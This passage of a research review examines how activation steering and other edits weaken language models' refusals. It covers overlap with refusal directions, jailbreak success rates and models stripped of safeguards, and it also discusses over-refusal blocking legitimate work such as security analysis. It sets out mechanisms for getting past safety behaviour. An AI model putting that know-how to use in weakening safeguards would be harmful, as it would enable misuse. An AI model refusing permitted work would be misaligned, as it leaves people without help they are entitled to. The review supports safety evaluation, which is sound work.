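Here n is the number of datasets outside the target area, and yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the model's scores on one of them before and after the edit. If an edit changes three scores by 0, 0 and 30 points, E is about 17, while the average change is 10, because the formula gives extra weight to a single large change. It also counts improvements and declines equally, so a high E means the edit had large side effects, but not necessarily harmful ones.

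All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviour, which includes flattering users and needlessly prolonging conversations, deteriorated by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals often made models worse at simple moral dilemmas, by up to 26%. Edits meant to reduce hallucination shifted one model's political views up to 25% to the right and another's up to 28% to the left. Siu and colleagues report these patterns but don't claim to explain them.

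The default procedure in these experiments rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount, but this did not prevent the side effects. A developer who edits refusals should therefore test the model on more than harmful requests, since the edit may also change how it judges a moral question or treats its users.

### Edits that make a model refuse more

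In the audit by Li and colleagues, vectors for opposition to LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer by the usual measure, attack success. But they also made models refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen models, the false refusal rate rose sharply as the researchers strengthened the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights. A vector for self-awareness made models refuse fewer harmless requests but also made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

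Deliberately steering a model towards refusal has a similar drawback. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening features linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including attempts spread over several turns, but lowered its performance on several standard tests, even on safe inputs. Siu and colleagues left such edits out of their benchmark because earlier work had found that the edits make models refuse indiscriminately.

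This evidence rules out the simple view that any disturbance of the activations erodes safety.

### Why an edit's purpose is a poor guide

An edit made for a good purpose can also weaken refusals. In their audit, Li and colleagues found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety. A developer who wanted a model to show less prejudice might subtract the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which would tend to make jailbreaks more successful. A developer worried about AI systems colluding could cause the same problem by subtracting the vector for coordination. But steering away from sycophancy would tend to make jailbreaks less successful, and nothing in the three aims would lead a developer to expect this difference.

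Examining the vector may help, but it can't replace a safety test. Li and colleagues attribute the changes in safety to overlap between a trait vector and the refusal direction, which suggests that developers could screen out vectors with a large overlap. But Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their 30 most harmful features and a refusal direction. The average similarity was 0.027, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap, so a screen based on that direction alone would have missed these features.

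A quick trial with a few harmful requests is also unreliable. The worst feature in *The Rogue Scalpel* led to harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that produced harmful answers in one category was rarely much more likely than average to do so in another. If an edit made a model comply with 4.6% of harmful requests, the average for those features, and each request were an independent trial, a test with 20 requests would find no harmful answer about 39% of the time. A test with 100 would miss the problem less than 1% of the time.

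## Why can a small shift in activations weaken refusal so much?

Researchers have proposed three compatible explanations. An edit may overlap with the directions that control refusal, even if it was made for another purpose. It may change the first few words of an answer, which largely determine the rest. Or it may use up the model's safety margin, which is already smaller under a jailbreak than under a direct request. Each explanation has some support, but none accounts for all the results.

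### Overlap with the refusal direction

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score computed from its activations exceeds a threshold. The simplest such score multiplies each number in the activation h by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Mathematicians write this as ⟨w, h⟩, the inner product of h and the list of coefficients w, which here acts as a refusal direction. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes:

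⟨w, h + αv⟩ = ⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩

The edit changes the score of every request by the same amount, α⟨w, v⟩. That amount depends on the steering strength, the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Cosine similarity expresses the angle as a number:

cos(w, v) = ⟨w, v⟩ / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖w‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of w and v. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

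For example, let w be (0.8, 0.6) and let the model refuse above a score of 2. A harmful request produces the activation (4, 3) and scores 5. The same request inside a jailbreak produces (2, 1.5) and scores 2.5, so the model refuses both. A developer then steers with v = (−0.8, 0.6) and α = 2 for an unrelated purpose. The cosine similarity between v and w is only −0.28, but both scores fall by 0.56, to 4.44 and 1.94. The model still refuses the direct request but now answers the jailbreak. Reversing v would raise both scores by 0.56, and a vector at right angles to w, such as (−0.6, 0.8), would leave them unchanged at any strength.

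*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests whether this kind of overlap predicts the loss of safety in real models. For each of nine trait vectors, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity with a refusal direction and the average change in attack success per unit of steering strength. They then correlated the two measures within each model. A negative correlation means that vectors pointing away from refusal tended to make attacks more successful.

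| Model | Direct requests | First jailbreak template | Second jailbreak template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| Llama 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

The paper's main analysis uses the first template, where five models have correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 and Qwen 3B has essentially none. This exception is probably weak evidence about small models, because Qwen 3B shows a strong correlation in the other two tests. Steering changed its attack success under the first template by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little change for the overlap to predict.

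Each correlation is calculated from nine vectors, so the margin of error is wide. A measured value of −0.93 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to −0.99, though even −0.7 would be a substantial relationship.

The same overlap could also have a much larger effect under a jailbreak. On direct requests, a 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity was associated with an increase in attack success of 2 to 3 percentage points per unit of steering strength on all four Qwen models. Under the second jailbreak template, the increase was 3 points on Qwen 3B and 24 points on Qwen 32B.

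### Does the overlap cause the loss?

A correlation cannot show that the overlap weakens refusal, so Li and colleagues also ran an experiment. They removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, which made the cosine similarity exactly zero, and repeated the tests. The average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. If the overlap were the whole cause, attack success would have returned to its unedited level.

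The overlap therefore causes part of the change, but most of the change has another source. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the overlap undoes so little of the effect, even though the overlap predicts the effect well. First, refusal has several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. A vector that opposes the measured direction may also oppose others, and it still opposes those after the overlap with the measured direction is removed. Second, later layers may rebuild what the researchers removed. The formula above describes one layer, but the edited activations pass through many more, which can combine the remaining parts of the vector into a new push against refusal.

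Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used an automated search to find the single direction whose removal from the steering vector best restored refusals. On Qwen 7B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered the rate only to 33.6%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 15.7%.

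This fits the idea that the standard direction misses much of what controls refusal. But 15.7% is well below the unedited model's rate, so the change did more than undo damage. Removing a well-chosen component can turn the rest of a vector towards refusal. In the worked example, deleting the first number of v leaves (0, 0.6), which raises the refusal score by 0.36 per unit of strength, whereas the original vector lowered it by 0.28. The experiment therefore does not prove that the original vector contained a separate harmful part. It also does not rule out rebuilding by later layers, because the search scored each candidate by the model's output, after all the layers had run.

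Overlap alone explains other results less well. If an edit changes a refusal score by α⟨w, v⟩, reversing the vector should reverse the effect. This mostly happened on the two Qwen models that Li and Kasneci tested, but Llama 3.1 8B often became less safe in both directions. Under one jailbreak, a strength of 1.5 raised attack success by 36.7 points and −1.5 raised it by 13.2. A large enough shift may disrupt refusal regardless of its direction.

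The most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* present a similar problem, because they barely overlapped with a refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, and the average for these features was only slightly higher.

Overlap is also a weak guide to side effects in general. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with seven to eight billion weights towards one of seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and measured the effect on the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, overlap (cosine similarity) weakly predicted whether another behaviour would increase or decrease (a rank correlation of 0.29) but not the size of the change (0.04). For pushes of equal relative size, the average side effect about two fifths of the way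 through the model was at least twice that at any other depth tested.

Raj measured preferences between two written answers, not responses to harmful requests, and many of the behaviours have no obvious connection. The low correlations therefore don't contradict the much higher ones for refusal, but they are a reason not to assume that a vector with little overlap will have only small side effects.

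### A boundary in a two-dimensional plot

The threshold in the worked example is a simplification, but Xiong and colleagues looked for something like it in Llama 3 8B. They first showed that a linear classifier, which computes a score of the form ⟨w, h⟩, could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy across the model's layers. This makes a simple threshold plausible, although the classifier may rely on information that doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

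They then plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, and drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests. After steering towards compliance, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the line, compared with 58.2% after steering towards JSON.

These percentages are weak evidence that harmful requests crossed a boundary inside the model. A t-SNE plot distorts distances and directions, so a straight line on it need not match any boundary in the full activation space. Xiong and colleagues describe the line as illustrative. The plot also doesn't match the model's behaviour. Steering towards compliance reduced Llama 3's refusals of harmful SorryBench requests far more than steering towards JSON did, even though almost equal shares of points crossed the line.

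A more informative test would apply the original classifier to the steered activations, without flattening them, and check whether the requests that cross the classifier's boundary are the ones the model answers.

### Early commitment to an answer

Overlap concerns what happens inside the model before a token appears. A second explanation concerns how one token affects the next. The probability of a complete answer y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

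P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on the request and on everything the model has written so far. A refusal is by far the most likely continuation after "I'm sorry, but", and an answer is by far the most likely after "Here are the steps".

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time for some harmful request. It never gives a harmful answer after a refusing opening, but it gives one 90% of the time after any other opening. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If an edit reduces the share of refusing openings to 70%, that chance rises to 0.30 × 0.9, or 27%, even though the model continues from each opening as before.

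Xiong and colleagues build on a hypothesis by Qi and colleagues (2024), who argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. To see whether steering acts there, they collected 125 harmful answers to HarmBench requests from another model. They fed these answers token by token to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, with and without steering, and compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

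D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two versions assign to a possible next token s. The divergence is zero if these probabilities are the same for every token. If the first version assigns 95% to a refusing token and 5% to an alternative, and the second assigns them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.33. If the second assigns them 94% and 6% instead, the divergence is about 0.001.

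For both models, and for steering towards either compliance or JSON, the divergence was largest in the first few tokens and quickly levelled off. The early peak was especially large on harmful requests. This suggests one reason a formatting edit might weaken refusal. If the model is more likely to start with the opening bracket of a JSON object, it is less likely to start with an apology, and it then continues the object it has begun.

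The measurement is consistent with early commitment but does not establish it. A divergence shows that the probabilities changed, but not that they moved away from refusal. Also, every answer in the harmful set was compliant. After a few tokens of such an answer, even the unedited model may expect compliance to continue, so the edited and unedited models would tend to agree on later tokens.

Li and Kasneci provide less direct but more informative evidence. When searching for vectors, they measured refusal of harmful requests over only the first four tokens of each answer. The resulting vectors still brought attack success close to or below the unedited model's level when a judge assessed the responses. Preserving refusal in the opening tokens was apparently enough to preserve it in much of what followed, although the vectors remained active throughout each answer.

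In the experiment by Yang and colleagues on reasoning models, reasoning written under steering still led to many harmful answers after the researchers switched steering off, so text can carry an edit's effect forward. But compliance was about twice as high when they left steering on, so the activations still mattered after the model had written its reasoning. In the few examples the researchers inspected, the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning omitted them, but they did not test whether those passages caused the refusals.

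A cautious opening does not guarantee a safe answer either, as the disclaimers before harmful answers in *The Rogue Scalpel* show.

### Lost safety margin

In the worked example, the direct request scored 5 against a threshold of 2, a margin of 3. The jailbreak had already reduced that margin to 0.5, and the edit removed the rest. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have seen no change.

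Real models choose tokens by probability rather than by a sharp threshold, but a similar effect occurs. Suppose an edit triples the odds of a harmful answer. A 0.1% chance becomes 0.3%, and a test with 100 requests would usually find no harmful answers either before or after the edit. If a jailbreak has already raised the chance to 30%, the same edit raises it to 56%.

Li and Kasneci measured this difference with steering vectors for three traits: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They used direct requests, three fixed jailbreak templates and three automated attacks. The next table gives the average increase in attack success, in percentage points, at a steering strength of 1.

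| Model | Direct requests | Range across the six jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 0.6 | 5.5 to 24.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.4 | 7.1 to 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 1.0 to 26.5 |

The Qwen results fit the margin explanation, but the Llama results fit it only partly, because one fixed template gained just 1 point while direct requests gained 8. Wrapping a request in a jailbreak does not always reduce the margin, perhaps because some models have learned to recognise well-known templates and refuse them.

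A small loss of margin matters more when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an edit raises an attacker's success rate per attempt from 1% to 3%. In a test with 100 prompts, harmful answers would rise from about one to about three, which could easily be chance. But if the attacker makes 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 78%.

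Repeated attempts may not be independent, as the formula assumes. A model set to always choose the most likely token will give the same answer to the same prompt, so asking again doesn't help. Some requests are also more likely to succeed than others. If the 1% average came from one request in 100 that always succeeds and 99 that never do, 50 attempts at a randomly chosen request would still succeed only 1% of the time, and the edit would raise this only to 3%. A provider might also block a user after repeated suspicious requests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

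### How training changes the effect of an edit

All three explanations depend on how a model produces refusals, which its safety training affects. Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal directions from the three training methods described earlier. In all three of their base models, the directions from imitation and from comparison of preferred and rejected answers were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on written reasoning. A refusal direction is therefore specific to one trained version of a model, so a developer who retrains a model cannot assume that an earlier overlap measurement still applies.

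The training method also changed how strongly the models responded to steering. Nguyen and colleagues steered two versions of Gemma-2-9B towards refusal at the layers where each version's refusal direction was most pronounced. At the same strength, attack success fell by 18.8 percentage points in the version trained on written reasoning and by 8 points in the version trained by imitation. When they instead steered the layers with the greatest measured influence on refusal, it fell by only 5.8 and 4.6 points, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may amplify the edit. That would fit the high compliance that Yang and colleagues saw when their model wrote new reasoning under steering.

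The base model also mattered, because a steering strength that amounts to a small shift in one model can incapacitate another. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation, a strength of 5 cut the score on a general-knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a strength of 10 cut it to zero. Gemma's scores stayed stable at strengths up to 20.

Some models may also compensate for an edit. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a single attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that pass information between tokens) in the Gemma version trained by imitation, attack success barely changed. They attribute this to other components making up for the change, which would support the idea that a model can rebuild a component after its removal. However, they inferred the compensation from the weak result rather than observing it directly.

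Most of these experiments steered towards refusal, so they don't show how the training method affects the loss of safety when a developer steers the other way. In the one clear exception, Nguyen and colleagues steered a Gemma model that over-refused after training on preferred and rejected answers. Its false refusal rate fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only slightly. This may be because the model had more margin to lose before more attacks succeeded. Before the edit, it had given harmful answers to only 3.4% of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the lowest rate of any model in the study.

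## Does a lower refusal rate lead to more harm in the world?

A lower refusal rate can lead to more harm, but nobody appears to have traced the whole path from an edit to a crime or an injury. A harmful answer usually does damage only if the model has the relevant capability, the answer is correct enough to use, the user can't get the same help elsewhere, no other safeguard stops the answer, and someone acts on it.

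As a rough model, these conditions multiply:

H = N × Δp × u × m × g × a

Here H is the expected number of additional harmful acts, N is the number of harmful requests, and Δp is the increase in the share of those requests that the model answers. Of the additional answers, u is the share that are usable, m is the share of usable answers that are unavailable elsewhere, g is the share of those that other safeguards miss, and a is the share of those that someone acts on.

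Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests and an edit raises the share it answers by 30 percentage points, which adds 3,000 answers. Suppose also that 20% of those answers are usable, 10% of the usable ones are unavailable elsewhere, other safeguards miss half of those, and users act on 1% of what gets through. The edit then leads to an expected 0.3 additional harmful acts. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. A rise in attack success rate measures only the increase in the share of harmful requests answered. The severity of the acts also matters, since an expected 0.3 attacks with a biological weapon would be a catastrophe, while the same number of scam emails would be trivial.

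Some requests can lead to harm in fewer steps. A threat or a sexual text about a child is harmful in itself, and the user needs no further skill to cause harm with it.

### What current models can do

An edit that reduces refusals cannot give a model skills it lacks, so the harm it could enable depends on what the model can already do. The most capable models could now do serious damage in computer security. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the computer's browser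 opened a file.

Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons capabilities into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Claude Opus 5. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but acknowledged uncertainty.

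The CB-2 question is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the highly specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic concluded that even Claude Mythos 5.1 could not do this. Anthropic had been less confident about the earlier Mythos 5, and believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

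These are the developers' own judgements, and they concern hosted models. The small open-weight models in most of the steering experiments would help an attacker far less. But the gap between hosted and open-weight models is narrowing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best hosted models overall but outperforms some of them on particular tasks. Small models can also be good enough for simple misuse, such as writing scam messages.

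### Do the answers help anyone?

A model's fluent answer to a dangerous question can still be wrong or leave out something that people learn only through practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a standard laboratory virus that isn't dangerous.

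Four of the people with access to the models (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with access greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

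Partial progress suggests that access to models had a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those who succeeded did so about six days earlier. More people in the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, access made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

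In the participants' records, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why the benefit was small. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner but requested the correct ones about as often as the other participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial compared novices who had access to a model with novices who did not, so it cannot show how much harm refusals prevent or edits add. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain any poor help they gave. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models have improved since mid-2025 and people may learn to use them better. A trial with novices is also weak evidence about skilled teams,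 who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### What could the user get elsewhere?

A harmful answer adds little risk if the user could easily have found the same information on a website. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that a fair assessment of open-weight models should consider only their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies.

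*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' method in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines the existing defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk that open models add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that risk, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. That conclusion predates the models that OpenAI and Anthropic now place at their higher capability levels.

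Whether an edit that makes a model refuse less leads to more harm depends on who uses the model. Suppose a hospital steers Llama 3.1 8B to refuse less. A determined criminal gains almost nothing, because anyone can already download a version of that model with its refusals removed. But a patient in crisis who asks the hospital's chatbot about methods of self-harm may never look for another model, so a dangerous answer could lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened.

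Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to policy. If every developer compares its model with those already released, each can conclude that its own contribution is negligible, even though together they have made dangerous help much easier to get. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a comparison at the time of release cannot settle how much harm an open-weight model will cause, because people can fine-tune it further and weaken its protections. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

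### Safeguards outside the model

A provider that hosts a model can intervene even after the model has agreed to help. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, monitoring of past conversations and restrictions on accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose an edit reduced a model's refusal rate from 91.5% to 59%, and a separate classifier blocked 90% of the model's harmful answers. The share of requests for which a harmful answer reached the user would rise from 0.85% to 4.1%. Without the classifier, it would rise from 8.5% to 41%. The edit makes harmful answers almost five times as common in both cases, but the absolute increase is ten times as large without the classifier. This assumes that the classifier works equally well on every answer. A jailbreak that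 works on the model may also work on the classifier, which would weaken the protection.

OpenAI says that some of its classifiers read the model's activations, so an edit that changes those activations may also change what the classifiers detect. OpenAI has not reported a failure of this kind, but the possibility is a reason to test the edited model and the classifier together.

Hosting a model also lets its provider see misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no conversations to inspect or accounts to ban.

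An open-weight model's trained refusals are often its only safeguard, and a weak one against a determined person. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Refusals may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and they protect users of any service that runs the original model.

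### How widely do models without refusals circulate?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search of Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing AI models, covering releases between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 3,471 original models whose makers had removed safety behaviour, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Releases of original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025.

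Removal is difficult because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. But three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so acting against a few distributors would affect more of the supply than acting against individual makers.

By the end of September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to a count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This count is not directly comparable with the figures from 10a Labs, whose researchers used GPT-5 to classify each repository instead of relying on its description. They did not have people check the classifications, so their figures are approximate too.

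Many "uncensored" models were not made with activation-level edits. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 11,598 models without adequate safeguards, of which only 548 were made by abliteration. Others were made by fine-tuning or merging models, and about three quarters were compressed versions of other models. The most popular model in the study, with more than 19 million downloads, was a base model that had never had safeguards.

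Download counts are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate them. They can understate use too, because a large organisation may download a model once and then use it constantly.

Altered models answer far more harmful requests. According to 10a Labs, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Tech Against Terrorism scored Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 for refusing to help terrorists and an abliterated version at about 3. The test measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer.

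Estimates of how many applications of these models are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended the models, and its classifier labelled 25% as explicitly malicious. Two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications for Lin and colleagues and judged 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious services. The two groups used different search methods and definitions, so the true share remains unclear. An application's description also shows only what its maker intended, and people may have used it differently.

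### Have altered models contributed to crimes?

Criminals have shown interest in models that do not refuse. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings among 16,106, most of them advertisements for applications. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service of this kind offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. These advertisements are evidence that people hope to sell such services, but they do not show that customers have used them to commit crimes.

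A chatbot sold as "uncensored" may run on a model the seller has not altered. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals that researchers traced to jailbroken access to Grok, a hosted model. Restricting altered open-weight models would not have stopped this service.

The evidence that extremists use AI in general is better. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023 and that groups have repeatedly exploited leading models. This does not establish that they needed models with refusals removed. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested. The organisation wants public repositories to ban altered models, so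 it had a strong reason to publicise any such evidence it found.

The case closest to documented illegal use involves text that is itself harmful. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran partly on uncensored open-weight models. They cite reporting that it offered prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service had rules against such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users looked for ways around the rules. The case shows that uncensored models can support a service where this abuse occurs, but not how much of it the models' original safeguards would have prevented.

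None of these sources identifies a specific attack or fraud that depended on a model with its refusals removed. The link between lower refusal rates and real-world harm is therefore unproven, but the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider, and police may not discover or disclose which model a suspect used.

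Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If so, even modest help from a model could be dangerous when it reaches one of the few people who want to carry out such an attack. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices in biology only part of the capability they lacked, but its results do not apply to cyberattacks, where a model can do much of the work itself.

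### When refusals make people less safe

Refusals can also cause harm by blocking people who protect others. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, although the attacker, in the company's words, "was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

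This is strong evidence that over-refusal can hinder defence, but weaker evidence for removing refusals. Hugging Face names the developer's own release of GLM-5.2 and does not mention altering it. The obstacle may also have been a separate classifier, as with Claude Fable 5, rather than the hosted models' own refusals.

Providers can instead give trusted defenders greater access. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and then expand access for defensive work. It acknowledged that its safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted and could interrupt legitimate tasks. This approach keeps the strictest limits on unknown users, but it leaves out defenders who have not yet been approved, and they may need access urgently in an emergency.

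The case for fewer refusals is strongest when the information is public and easy to use, because a refusal then wastes an honest user's time and barely slows a dishonest one. The case is much weaker when the model would do skilled work that the user could not do or buy elsewhere, such as finding an unknown flaw in a protected system. An edit that makes the model refuse less overall does not distinguish between these cases, so a developer cannot justify the risk of helping with skilled work by pointing out that sharing public information is harmless.

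## What should a safety evaluation after an edit contain?

The evaluation should compare the edited configuration with the unedited model on the same prompts, under the conditions in which people will use it. It should measure the edit's benefits as well as its drawbacks, with enough prompts to detect a loss large enough to matter. No standard protocol for activation-level edits appears to exist, but recent studies contain most of the components for one.

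### What to compare

An attack success rate of 40% after an edit means little on its own. If the unedited model's rate was 38%, the edit may have changed nothing, but if it was 10%, the edit did serious damage. Goyal and Daumé therefore report each result as a difference:

Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

M is the unedited model, M′ is the steered model, and m is a measure such as the share of safe answers. Both models should have the same system prompt, tools, external safeguards and decoding settings, so that the edit is the only difference.

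Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, even one built from harmless examples. They advise developers to test the model with and without steering before release.

If operators can adjust the steering strength, the evaluation should cover every strength they will use. Harm can peak at a middle strength, as it did in Cao and colleagues' experiment, so testing only the strongest setting is not enough. A developer can limit the number of tests by offering a few fixed settings instead of a continuous range.

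Some edits switch on only for certain requests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends testing such an edit both when it switches on for exactly the intended requests and when it is always on. It also recommends including tasks the unedited model gets right at least 95% of the time. If performance on these tasks collapses when the edit is always on, the edit may have pushed the model towards a particular answer instead of improving its reasoning. For a refusal edit, the always-on test shows how much harm could follow if the edit switches on for the wrong request.

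Two further comparisons help interpret the result. The first repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length, to check whether the chosen direction matters. The second replaces the edit with a change to the system prompt, because a developer who can get the same benefit that way may not need the edit.

### What to test

Each test in the next table can reveal a problem that the others miss.

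| Test | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary and borderline harmless requests | Whether the edit reduces unnecessary refusals |
| Direct harmful requests | Whether someone can get a harmful answer by simply asking |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Whether known disguises work better than before |
| Adaptive jailbreaks | Whether a persistent attacker succeeds more often |
| Long conversations | Whether refusals weaken over many turns |
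| Tool use | Whether the model takes harmful actions |
| General ability | Whether the edit damages knowledge, reasoning or fluency |
| Other traits | Whether truthfulness, privacy, bias or other behaviour changes |

Borderline requests should include real ones that the model wrongly refused, with private details removed. For example, a court that wants help with criminal judgments learns little from a general over-refusal test. The evaluation should also pair some harmless requests with similarly worded harmful ones, such as questions about poisoning rats and poisoning a neighbour's dog, to check whether the edit improved the model's judgement or only made it answer both.

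*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also supports testing both sides of a behaviour. An edit to reduce sycophancy made a model agree less with false statements, as intended, but also with correct ones. A test with only false statements would have shown an improvement. The paper proposes making paired tests of correct and false statements a standard part of evaluation before deployment.

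Fixed jailbreaks are easy to run and repeat, so they suit comparisons between versions. But Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning an edit until it resists a known set may not protect against new attacks, so evaluators should keep some jailbreaks that the edit's developers have never seen.

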